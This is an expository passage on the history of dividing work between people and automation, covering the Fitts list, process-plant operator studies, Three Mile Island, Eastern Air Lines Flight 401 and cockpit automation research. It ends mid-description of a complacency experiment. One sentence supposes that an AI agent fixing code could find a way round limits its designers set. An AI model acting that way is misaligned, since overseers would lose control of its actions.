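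De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they defend the rest of the report, outside the list. They point out that it described loss of skill, the difficulty of taking over and several degrees of automation long before these became standard topics, and that critics rarely give it credit for this. They also reply to Jordan that the list does not reduce people to machines, because it names human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as reasoning from particular cases to general rules. That reply was reasonable in 2011, but it depended on what machines could do at the time.

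### The human column in 2026

The report's claim that people are better than machines at recognising patterns was the first to become outdated. In 1951 no instrument could pick out one car from every angle and under every layer of dust. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite programs that surpassed people at recognising faces and at lip-reading under certain conditions. Ordinary phones now have software that recognises objects and people in photographs taken from many angles. People may still do better in particular cases, but the claim no longer holds in general.

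People have also lost much of their advantage in long-term memory. A large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, can answer questions on more medicine, law and engineering than any one person could learn. It can also meet the second half of the list's requirement, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, even when a question is worded in an unfamiliar way. An experienced controller still knows things about one airport that nobody has written down, but this advantage disappears if someone records the information and gives it to the model.

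This entry would be hard to defend today as a general human advantage, because machine learning derives general rules from particular cases. Weather models trained on decades of observations now produce forecasts without anyone having programmed the laws of physics into them. Such a model arguably has not stated a principle as Einstein did, since its rule is spread over millions of numbers that nobody can read. But AI systems have also settled mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, with proofs that mathematicians can follow.

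Fitts and his colleagues argued in 1951 that a machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned, so a person was needed in the system to improvise. An AI agent asked to repair a program can now read the error message, write a fix, test it and try something else if the fix fails, even though its designers did not list those attempts in advance. This flexibility is also a reason to monitor the agent, because it may find a way round a limit that its designers meant it to respect.

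The machine column has changed too. Fitts and colleagues counted uniformity among the chief strengths of machines. Ordinary programs still have it, but a language model may give two different answers to the same request. Machines are therefore no longer a single category, and a designer may have to choose between a person, an ordinary program and an AI model for each function.

Fitts and Jordan both assumed that engineers had to describe a task exactly before they could build a machine to do it, so any task nobody could describe had to be left to people. That assumption no longer holds, because engineers have since trained machines to recognise faces and hold conversations without knowing how people do either.

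Comparing the strengths of people and machines is still worthwhile if the comparison is specific. A general list of what each is good at goes out of date too quickly, but an engineer can test a named AI system against trained people on a defined task and repeat the test when the system changes. Fitts and colleagues called for something similar in the first item of their research programme, which was to find ways to measure people against particular machines at certain tasks.

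But even accurate tests would not settle the allocation. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a process based on asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. Designers have to divide the work only if one of the answers is no. As machines improve, complete automation will more often be achievable, and a designer who still wants a person present for emergencies will have little to give that person except watching. The 1951 group advised against giving people that job. Their argument about alertness is a reason to leave people some active work even where a machine would do it better, since they will need to know the traffic when the machine stops.

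## Process plant operators, from the first studies to Three Mile Island

By the 1950s many workers in refineries, paper mills and power stations already had the job that Fitts and his colleagues had warned against, watching automatic controllers and taking over when something went wrong. The British psychologist Edward Crossman studied these plants to find out what skill the work still required, and the British government published his booklet *Automation and Skill* in 1960. He thought the work now required judgement instead of manual skill, because turning a valve takes no dexterity. Operators had to notice small signs of trouble, sometimes a sound or a smell, and know how the plant would respond to each control. They also had to predict what the plant would do, because most plants respond slowly.

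Theories of manual control came mostly from flying and driving, where a person makes continuous movements and sees the result within seconds. Attwood (1969), in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, pointed out that a paper machine responds far more slowly. He worked for a paper company and studied how operators controlled basis weight, the weight of paper per unit area.

### Controlling a slow process

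In 1962 Crossman and Cooke reported an experiment in which people used an electric heater to bring a bath of water to a set temperature and hold it there. The water took time to respond to the heater. Beginners tended to keep the heat up until the thermometer reached the target, so the temperature then rose past it. With practice, people relied less on the latest reading. They turned the heater down early, waited, and then made small corrections.

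The delay in a paper mill shows why waiting works. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) mentions a mill where changes at the start of the process appeared in the finished paper four minutes later and 50 yards away. Two operators of such a machine might each have to switch from paper of 60 grams per square metre to paper of 70, checking the weight every two minutes. One would correct the full error shown on the gauge each time, while the other would also allow for earlier changes that had not yet reached the finished paper.

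| Minute | Reacting: weight | Reacting: change made | Predicting: weight | Predicting: change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | +10 | 60 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | +10 | 60 | none |
| 4 | 70 | none | 70 | none |
| 6 | 80 | −10 | 70 | none |
| 8 | 80 | −10 | 70 | none |
| 10 | 70 | none | 70 | none |
| 12 | 60 | +10 | 70 | none |

At minute 2 the paper still weighs 60, so the reacting operator adds another 10 although the first 10 is already on its way. The weight then swings between 60 and 80 every twelve minutes as long as the operator keeps doing this. If the operator corrects only half the error each time, the swings die away. The paper overshoots to 72.5 and settles close to 70 after about 14 minutes, compared with four minutes for the operator who predicts.

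To predict the paper's weight, an operator must know how far the valve moves it and how long the change takes to arrive. An operator who misjudges the valve's effect by a tenth gets paper of 69 or 71 and can correct it with one more small change, but one who believes the delay is two minutes when it is four does exactly what the reacting operator does. Engineering students at the University of Cambridge learn about such delays from a shower heater, and find that stronger corrections help only up to a point.

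In 1974 Elwyn Edwards and Frank Lees, of Loughborough University, gathered much of the early research in *The Human Operator in Process Control*. Bainbridge later summarised several of these studies as showing that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly with the fewest possible actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. The collection also covered how operators recognise a broken instrument. Lees and a colleague had found that operators look for readings that are stuck at one end of the scale, unnaturally still, or inconsistent with other readings. This is also a form of prediction, because the operator has to know what the instrument should show.

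### Thinking aloud at the furnaces

Bainbridge's contribution to the collection concerned a steelworks operator who divided electricity among five furnaces. Each furnace went through a cycle of about five hours, with some stages drawing a great deal of power and others little or none. The electricity board set a limit for each half-hour and charged heavily for exceeding it, but using less than the limit meant making less steel. The operator could give a furnace 0, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the power its stage required, but cutting the power at certain stages affected the quality of the steel.

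Suppose the limit works out at an average of 50 megawatts, and the furnaces draw 60 for the first fifteen minutes. A beginner cuts the power, but an experienced operator knows that one furnace is about to finish a stage and will then draw 20 megawatts less. That brings the second fifteen minutes down to 40 and the average to 50, so the operator should do nothing.

Experienced operators and university students ran a computer simulation of this job while thinking aloud. They took only nine or ten actions an hour, too few to reveal how they made decisions, so Bainbridge analysed the transcripts, known as verbal protocols. She divided them into short phrases and worked out about a dozen routines that would account for most of the phrases.

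The routines formed two main activities. When power use was within limits, the operator checked each furnace in turn, noting what stage it had reached, what would come next and whether that change would matter. When power use was outside the limits, the operator checked whether a coming change would correct it before choosing which furnace's power to cut. Experienced operators had therefore worked out the next important event and the next action to take most of the time. They often worked from this remembered picture without looking at the panel again.

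Beginners at first reacted to errors as they appeared and only slowly learned to take future events into account. They also reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped them by stage.

The remembered picture could be out of date. An operator might plan to cut the power when furnace C changed stage, fail to reconsider after furnace A changed first, and make a cut that was no longer necessary. Operators also did not watch the power meter while thinking about something else, and sometimes noticed a significant change in the reading only after finishing what they were doing. Interruptions from outside the task, such as a question about sugar in their tea, did no harm, because the operators went back to where they had been.

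This evidence is detailed but has limits. The students and the experienced operators hardly differed in their measured control of the furnaces, so the case that they thought differently rests on what they said. People cannot report everything they think, and habitual decisions tend to go unreported. Bainbridge's operators often stated how large a change they would make without giving a reason, and other researchers had found the same with other slow processes. In a separate analysis of the same task, *The Influence of Display type on Decision Making* (2021), Bainbridge found that experienced operators seemed to decide from rough estimates of the readings rather than exact figures. Umbers (1976) used the think-aloud method with engineers who controlled a gas grid, after an initial observational study suggested that the method would give more detail.

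The important finding for automation is that operators built their mental picture of the process by controlling it. This supported the 1951 group's warning about people who only stand by, and Bainbridge made the finding a main argument of her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, worked on similar questions for nuclear plants. He developed a distinction between three kinds of behaviour during the 1970s and set it out fully in 1983. In skill-based behaviour, a practised person acts smoothly without conscious attention, like a driver keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to use an understanding of the system to work out what is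 happening, form a plan and consider what the plan would do.

Rasmussen illustrated the distinction with a flow meter, which an operator can use in three ways. An operator holding the flow at a target closes the gap between needle and target by adjusting the valve, almost without thinking. If the valve is shut and the needle still shows a small flow, the operator follows a familiar rule and recalibrates the meter. If the needle shows the same flow after recalibration, the rule has failed, and the operator has to start thinking about the pipes and whether there is a leak.

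Each kind of behaviour leads to a different kind of error. An operator can slip while performing a skilled action, apply a good rule in the wrong situation, or reason from a false idea of how the plant works. In a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's 1983 paper, Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, credits Rasmussen with showing that error depends on how demanding a task is and how well experience has prepared the operator for it. Before that, he writes, researchers had generally tried to predict an operator's performance much as they would a mechanical part's.

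The distinction is better for describing behaviour than for forecasting it, because an observer cannot always tell from an action whether the operator followed a rule or worked out what to do. Rasmussen and his colleagues knew they needed more evidence. In 1981, Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen's *Notes on Human Performance Analysis* proposed a way to combine four sources of data on nuclear operators, from real plants and simulators. By then the accident at Three Mile Island had happened, and the distinction fitted it very well.

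### 28 March 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. Its second reactor had been in commercial service for three months when the accident happened. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reconstructed the night of the accident in detail.

In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the hot core under such high pressure that it does not boil. The water then passes through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply, the feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. A tall tank called the pressuriser is connected to the reactor's own water and keeps it under pressure. It normally holds water and steam, and the steam acts as a cushion. The pressuriser had a relief valve at the top and a water gauge. The reactor vessel had no gauge, so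 operators judged the amount of water in the whole system by the level in the pressuriser.

The feedwater pumps stopped about half a minute after four in the morning, while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. The turbine shut down automatically, and pressure in the reactor rose because the steam generators no longer removed enough heat. After three seconds the relief valve opened, as designed. After eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced several per cent of the heat generated at full power, so the fuel would need cooling for a long time.

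At thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, and a light on the panel went out, but the valve stuck open. The company had installed the light after trouble with the same valve a year earlier. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical command to open, but the crew took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed.

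The emergency feedwater pumps had started, but somebody had left the valves on both pipes closed, so no water reached the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed this, and the crew missed the other. An operator found the valves after eight minutes and opened them. The Kemeny Commission thought the delay added to the confusion but made little difference to the outcome.

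After two minutes, with the pressure still falling, the emergency cooling system came on automatically and began to pump about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The level in the pressuriser was rising quickly. The crew had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure and damage the pipes. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

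The water level in the pressuriser was rising because water was boiling elsewhere. At about 580°F, water stays liquid only while the pressure is above roughly 1,300 pounds per square inch, and about five and a half minutes into the accident the pressure fell below that. At the pressures that followed, a pound of steam takes up nearly twenty times as much room as a pound of water. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the open valve at its top. The gauge showed the pressuriser's level correctly, but the reactor was losing water throughout.

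Other instruments held clues, and the crew had an explanation for most of them:

| What the crew could see | What was happening | How they took it |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | The valve had no power but was open | The valve had closed |
| The pressuriser was filling up | Steam was pushing water into it | The system had too much water |
| The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, at times 285°F | Steam was escaping through it | The valve had leaked for weeks, and had just opened briefly |
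| The main coolant pumps shook | They were pumping steam mixed with water | The pumps might break |
| Neutron readings rose | Steam blocks fewer neutrons than water does | The chain reaction might be restarting |

To save the coolant pumps, the crew shut down two of them after 74 minutes and the other two after 101. While the pumps ran, they had carried heat away from the core even with a mixture of steam and water. When they stopped, the steam and water separated, and the top of the core began to boil dry. By this time about 32,000 gallons had escaped, more than a third of the water in the system.

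At 6.22 a.m. the crew stopped the leak, after two hours and 22 minutes, by closing a block valve in line with the stuck relief valve. Most accounts credit Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift and, unlike the crew, had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut. Nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. The operators got a main coolant pump running again that evening. Inspections in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted. The thick containment building kept in most of the radioactivity, and the Kemeny Commission expected any effect on public health to be too small to detect.

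### A hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

Most of these alarms were individually sound. Engineers usually set an alarm by choosing a limit for one measurement, assuming that an operator will deal with one problem at a time. But a single fault can push dozens of measurements past their limits at once. When a pump stops, the low-flow alarm on its pipe is accurate but adds no information. The alarms also arrive in the order the limits are crossed, which may not be their order of importance.

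Operators continued to face too many alarms after Three Mile Island. In the eleven minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. A 1999 British industry guide advised that operators can cope with up to about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset.

### The Kemeny Commission and the earlier warnings

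The Commission reported in October 1979 that the control room was adequate for normal running but greatly inadequate for an accident. Some important instruments were on the back of the panel, including those for the tank that collected water from the relief valve. The crew could read temperature and pressure, but no display combined them to show that the water was boiling, so they would have had to check the readings against a table.

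Some specialists had already criticised control rooms like this one. In the 1970s Joseph Seminara and colleagues at Lockheed reviewed several American nuclear plants and found rows of identical levers. At one plant the operators had put beer-tap handles on two of them so they could tell them apart, the same remedy Chapanis had used in 1943.

The operators' training was as weak as the displays. The four men on duty had all served in the US Navy's nuclear programme and had passed the examinations that regulators required. But the simulator they had practised on was not programmed to show the pressuriser level rising while pressure fell. They had a rule for a full pressuriser but none for this combination. In Rasmussen's terms, they applied a familiar rule to a situation that called for knowledge-based reasoning, and their training had not given them the knowledge they needed.

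Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, already knew of a similar incident. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same type of reactor. The pressuriser level rose there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, the core was not damaged. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company, warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and asked the company to give operators new instructions. His colleagues were still discussing this when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

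The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In Strauch's summary, Perrow argued that in a system this complex, with parts that affect one another so quickly, a small fault can lead to results that neither designers nor operators expected. He called such events "normal accidents". His argument explains the crew's confusion well, but it is less convincing as a claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident, because Dunn had described its central mistake in writing a year earlier.

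### What regulators changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first orders were narrow. Within days, it told plants with the same type of reactor to keep the emergency pumps running until specified conditions were met. Operators could not stop the pumps for good until the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. The Commission soon required every plant of this general type to install instruments showing the actual position of relief valves and a meter showing how close the water was to boiling. It also required a technical adviser with engineering training on each shift.

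The TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force, which the regulators set up in May 1979, looked at longer-term questions in its final report. These included reviews of every control room, a display of the plant's safety status, working hours, computer systems that would analyse a disturbance for the operator, and the choice between manual and automatic operation. In the following years, utilities had to review their control rooms and put the most important safety readings on one display. A 1987 rule led them to train crews on simulators that matched their own plants.

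Utilities also rewrote their emergency procedures. Previously, operators had to identify the accident before they could look up the response. Under the new procedures, they started from symptoms, such as water close to boiling, and protected the core whatever the cause. This turned part of a knowledge-based task into a rule-based one, and it would have helped the crew in 1979 even if they had never realized that the valve was open.

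GPUSC, the engineering company of Three Mile Island's owners, reviewed the control room of the plant's undamaged first reactor. The review team included Thomas Sheridan, who had helped to define supervisory control. GPUSC said it carried out the review because of the general criticism of nuclear control rooms.

American power reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident and have run for more than four thousand since without another meltdown. Safety evidently improved, but so many things changed together that we cannot tell from the record how much of the improvement came from better displays.

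### Whether the crew should have left the pumps alone

Strauch recounts that some managers, designers and regulators concluded from the accident that plants would be safer without operators. They had a strong case on the decisive point, the emergency pumps, which came on automatically at the right time. The Kemeny Commission found that if the crew had left the pumps on during the early stages, the accident would have been relatively insignificant, even with the valve open.

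But the same night began with the failure of an automatic control. The system signaled the relief valve to close but did not check that it had. No automatic device closed the block valve, and a person eventually did. The emergency system also could not determine when to stop its pumps. Its designers had left that to the operators, who had seen the pumps start after minor upsets without a leak and had properly cut them back, so they could not always follow a rule of leaving the system alone.

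A better rule accounts for the cost of each mistake. Pumping water into a sound reactor might flood the pressuriser and damage some valves. Stopping the pumps during a leak can destroy the core, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. If unnecessary flooding cost $1 million, keeping the pumps on would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak was greater than about one in a thousand. The crew's training, however, emphasised the danger of too much water much more than the danger of too little.

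The case for blaming the displays is also strong, though they do not fully explain the accident. A light that showed the valve's real position would probably have ended the leak within minutes. The best evidence that the individuals were not at fault comes from the Davis-Besse plant, where a different crew saw the same rising level and made the same mistake. But the crew at Three Mile Island could also see that pressure was falling and the relief pipe was hot. They explained these signs away because they believed that a full pressuriser meant a full reactor, and a clearer gauge would have shown them the same high level. They needed either a direct measure of the water around the core or an understanding of why the pressuriser could be full when the reactor was not.

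The 50-degree rule was a sensible answer to both arguments. It left the automatic pumps running by default and gave operators a reading, independent of the pressuriser, to check before stopping them. But it worked only for a danger that engineers now understood, and researchers had no comparable rule for supervisory control in general. Sheridan, Rasmussen and seven other specialists acknowledged this when they met in Florida in February 1983. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported that researchers knew little about how best to divide functions between people and computers, or how errors arise between them, and that government and industry were adopting the new systems anyway.

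## Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 and NASA's studies of cockpit automation

On 29 December 1972, six years before Three Mile Island, an unlit indicator light also misled the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 near Miami. The three men spent about four minutes on the failed light while their aircraft descended into the Everglades. The crash became the best-known example of a crew failing to watch an autopilot, and researchers working with NASA used it when they began to ask how much of a pilot's job to automate.

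The aircraft, a Lockheed L-1011, was four months old and carried a new kind of digital recorder. The US National Transportation Safety Board printed 62 measurements from the recorder, so the board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes the flight almost second by second.

### The last minutes of Flight 401

The flight left New York that evening with 163 passengers and 13 crew. When the pilots lowered the wheels to land at Miami, the green light for the nose wheel stayed dark because both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew could not tell whether the wheel or only the light had failed, so at 11.34 p.m. they broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot, and a controller sent them west over unlit marshland on a moonless night.

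The first officer took the light apart and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain divided his attention between helping him and sending the flight engineer into a bay under the cockpit floor to look at the nose wheel through an optical sight. The engineer could see nothing in the dark, and an Eastern maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help him.

| Time before impact | What happened |
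|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | A slight jolt, after which the aircraft sank 100 feet before someone corrected it |
| 2 min 40 s | The first of several reductions in engine power, and the start of the final descent |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime, because the aircraft was 250 feet too low |
| 32 s | A question from the controller |
| 28 s | The crew's request to turn back to Miami |
| 7 s | The first officer's remark that they had done something to the altitude |
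| 2 s | The first beep from the radio altimeter |

Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the chime, and the recorder shows no attempt to climb after it. Just over a minute later, the controller noticed that his radar display showed the aircraft at 900 feet. He asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew took this as a question about the landing gear and asked to come back. Their answer reassured the controller, who was handling five other flights and knew that the display sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps of the radar. He had no duty to warn aircraft that they were too close to the ground, although the NTSB thought everyone in the system had some responsibility to point out an apparent danger.

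Five seconds before impact, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The aircraft hit the marsh in a left turn, descending at about 3,000 feet a minute. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board. The official count was 99 because it excluded two people who died of their injuries after the seven-day limit used at the time.

### How the autopilot stopped holding altitude

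The L-1011's autopilot could hold an altitude or, in a simpler mode called control wheel steering, keep the nose at whatever angle the pilot had last set. Pressing on the control wheel with a force of 15 to 20 pounds cancelled altitude hold and left the autopilot running in control wheel steering.

The jolt came just as the captain told the engineer to go below. The captain may have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak. From then on the autopilot held the nose steady, but nothing in its feedback loop measured altitude. An aircraft sinks if its power is reduced while its nose angle stays the same. The NTSB concluded that one or both pilots, probably looking only at the airspeed, had deliberately eased the throttles back because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. They would have expected the autopilot to hold the altitude.

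Little in the cockpit indicated the change. A light on the altitude selector went out, and the letters ALT disappeared from each pilot's panel. The crew also had little experience with the simpler mode, because Eastern's rules forbade pilots to use it. The aircraft's two autopilot computers did not match, so in one arrangement the first officer's panel would have kept showing ALT after altitude hold had stopped. The NTSB believed the crew was using the other arrangement and dismissed the mismatch as a cause.

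The official cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments. This is fair but incomplete. The altimeters worked, and no one had the job of watching them, but pilots also told investigators that crews relied on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. Flight 401's pilots had left altitude to the autopilot, which was still on but no longer controlling it.

### Whether a function should be automated

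By the end of the 1970s, cheap microprocessors could take over many more of the crew's tasks. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center in California argued that engineers could now usually automate a function, so they should ask whether to do it. Wiener and Curry suspected that cockpits might already be more automated than was best.

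They took the case for automation seriously. More than half of accidents involved human error, and fuel prices were rising so fast that, for one large American airline, a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 per cent. But they rejected the idea that automation eliminates human error, and collected examples of the ways it can fail:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The equipment fails | A device that should have levelled the aircraft at a chosen altitude did not, and the crew noticed only after descending well below it |
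| An equipment error leads to a crew error | An automatic system stopped a propeller for no reason, and the crew shut down the other engine |
| The crew sets the equipment up wrongly | A crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one and had to return after take-off |
| The crew acts on a false alarm | A false stall warning led a crew in Denver to abandon take-off at about 150 knots and overrun the runway |
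| The crew ignores a true alarm | A captain landed 61 knots too fast after three ground warnings and ran off the far end |
| The crew does not monitor | Flight 401 |
| The crew loses skill | An airline doubled part of its training for copilots moving from the L-1011 to the older Boeing 707 |

The propeller accident happened to a Nord 262, a small twin-engined airliner, just after leaving Los Angeles in March 1979. When an engine fails, its propeller creates drag unless the blades are turned edge-on to the wind, which pilots call feathering. Pilots in a hurry had sometimes feathered the propeller of the good engine, so designers added a device that sensed a loss of power and feathered the correct propeller automatically. On this flight a hose in the sensor broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although its engine was running normally. This led the crew to shut down the left engine,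 the kind of error the device was meant to prevent, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

Other autopilots failed so quietly that crews noticed late. Wiener and Curry cite a Pan American Boeing 707 that lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after its autopilot disengaged. They group Flight 401 with it and write that its autopilot had disengaged too, but the flight recorder showed that it had stayed on in another mode. The difference matters for design because an alarm for a disconnected autopilot would have caught the failure on the 707 but not the one on Flight 401.

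These cases show what can happen, but not how often. A collection of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident. Wiener and Curry also warned that their summaries simplified complicated events.

### Automating control and automating monitoring

Wiener and Curry counted warning systems as cockpit automation, along with the autopilot that people usually think of. An autopilot takes over control and leaves the pilot to monitor the machine, while a warning system monitors the pilot. Designers can choose the amount of each kind separately. A pilot might fly by hand with many automatic warnings, or let the autopilot fly with no warnings. Wiener and Curry associated manual work with fatigue, and automation of both kinds with boredom, complacency and a loss of competence.

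The ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, is automation of this second kind. After Flight 401, the NTSB urged the government to speed up a rule requiring such devices, and Congress made them compulsory in the mid-1970s. Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft that crews flew into the ground without realising it, in the United States and worldwide. Eleven years later, Billings (1991) confirmed a sharp decline in the countries that required the device, in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Controllers' radar also gained low-altitude alarms in the late 1970s, so the cockpit warning may not account for the whole decline, but it probably saved many lives.

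It did so despite frequent false alarms, which led some pilots to switch it off. Warnings also multiplied, because the industry tended to add one after each serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions, and the later 747 had 455. One fault could set off many warnings at once, as happened at Three Mile Island.

A reliable warning can also change what pilots do. Billings found signs that crews had come to treat some backup alarms as their main source of information. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit took off without setting the flaps, and in 1988 a Delta crew at Dallas did the same. Both crews had apparently missed the item on their checklists, and neither aircraft's alarm sounded to warn them. The alarm improved safety only as an addition to the checklist, so it lost some of its value if pilots relied on it instead.

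Wiener and Curry ended with 15 guidelines, which Wiener later reprinted in *Intervention Strategies*. For automatic control, they advised designers to build systems that behave in ways pilots can easily understand, do the task the way pilots want it done, and let pilots check what they have entered. They said airlines should train pilots to monitor and to recognise failures. If automation leaves pilots with very little to do, designers should give them meaningful duties related to flying. For automatic monitoring, designers should limit false alarms, show what condition triggered an alarm and how urgent it is, and let the crew quickly check whether the alarm is real.

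The guidelines are sensible, but they leave the hard decisions open. For example, they do not give an acceptable rate of false alarms, and making an alarm less sensitive to reduce false warnings also makes it miss more real problems. Wiener and Curry acknowledged that some of their advice conflicted and that their guidelines were not a specification.

### Surveys of Boeing 767 and 757 crews

The Boeing 767 and 757, which entered service in 1982 and 1983, gave NASA a chance to study automation before it caused accidents. Their nearly identical cockpits had computer screens in place of many dials. A flight management computer could guide the aircraft along a programmed route from shortly after take-off until after landing, and two pilots did the work that had often taken three.

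Curry (1985), in *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, studied 767 crews at three airlines. He analysed 102 questionnaires from volunteers, interviewed about 20 pilots and 8 of the senior pilots who checked them, and watched about 40 flights from the cockpit. The pilots liked the aircraft:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I enjoy flying the 767 more than older aircraft | 86% |
| I use the automatic devices a lot because I find them useful | 79% |
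| Automation reduces overall workload | 47% |
| Automation does not reduce overall workload, because there is more to watch | 53% |
| I fly part of every trip by hand to keep up my skills | 87% |
| I have serious concerns about the reliability of the new equipment | 26% |

About a quarter of the pilots described some confusion over how the autopilot and the automatic throttle worked together. Some reported that the throttles had reconnected unexpectedly, or that the aircraft had turned the wrong way. Curry could not always tell from these accounts whether the equipment had failed or the pilot had set it up wrongly.

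On at least four flights that Curry observed, the aircraft began to level off early and cut its power after the pilots had already selected a higher altitude, and both pilots were surprised each time. When the automation did something they did not want, most pilots reprogrammed it, and a few switched it off and flew by hand. In at least six cases, reprogramming did not help at first or made things worse, and the pilot seemed less and less sure of what was happening. Curry recommended training many pilots to turn the automation off instead of trying to fix such problems by reprogramming it.

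*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic but had mixed feelings about workload and errors. Fifty-five per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, even after a year or more on the aircraft. In slides on the findings, titled *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener noted that automation could raise or lower the workload and that crews spent less time looking outside near airports. Air traffic control also kept crews from using some of the automation's most advanced features. A controller's late change of runway could require a lot of typing at a busy moment.

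Later results suggest that pilots' surprise did not simply reflect a new type of aircraft. In 1998 Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of Wiener's 36 statements to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. The 562 pilots with usable replies had more than twice as much experience of the aircraft as Wiener's, yet their answers were very similar, if slightly more favourable. Only one in five pilots returned the form, so the survey may over-represent those with strong opinions. Surveys also measure what pilots are willing to report. When Hutchins and colleagues asked whether pilots always checked the panel that shows the autopilot's mode, several wrote in the margin that they did not, but knew they should.

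### Mode errors

The mode panel matters because the same action can have different results in different modes. On Flight 401, reducing the power would have been harmless if altitude hold had been on. Curry saw the same potential for error in the 767's control wheel steering, which its pilots rarely used.

In an experiment published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested pilots' knowledge of the automation's modes. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 through a scenario with many tasks that required understanding the automation. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, most said they would pull the throttles back but did not mention first disconnecting the automatic throttle. It would still be active at that speed and would push the levers forward again. Some pilots knew the rule when asked about it directly but did not apply it during the scenario.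 Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots had gaps in their understanding of the system and often lost track of its mode, especially when something unusual happened.

They later put 18 experienced pilots of the more automated Airbus A320 through a full simulated flight. Many of the errors were failures to act, in which the automation changed mode without a direct command and the pilot did not notice or step in. These changes are hard to follow because the mode can depend on altitude, speed, earlier entries and built-in limits as well as on the last button pressed. Both experiments used scenarios designed to expose these problems, so they show where pilots' understanding fails but not how often it fails in ordinary flying.

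An A320 crash near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992 is the usual example of a fatal mode error. The pilots could set the descent as an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and small display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as −3.3, and a speed of 3,300 feet a minute as −33. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet a minute. The aircraft descended almost four times as fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, attributes the crash to the wrong mode and the similar displays. The French investigators considered this the most likely explanation but could not rule out others. The airline had not fitted a ground proximity warning system.

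Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with all four digits. That removed one source of confusion, but the larger problem is the number of modes and the ways of moving between them. Gawron describes a study from 2000 that counted the possible paths through the automatic systems of several Boeing aircraft. The mode changes with the most paths were also the ones that pilots found troublesome. In 2013, an industry and government working group found that mode confusion was still occurring.

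### An experiment on automation complacency

Pilots often blamed their own mistakes on complacency, but Wiener objected that nobody had defined the word well enough to measure it. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tried to measure it in a 1993 experiment. Twenty-four non-pilots performed three computer tasks loosely based on cockpit work. They kept a moving marker on target and managed fuel levels by hand, while an automatic system monitored engine gauges and corrected faults. If the system missed a fault, the participant had to spot it and press a key.

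Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute period. For some people the automatic system always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it switched between catching 14 and catching 9 from one ten-minute period to the next. Each person worked four half-hour sessions.

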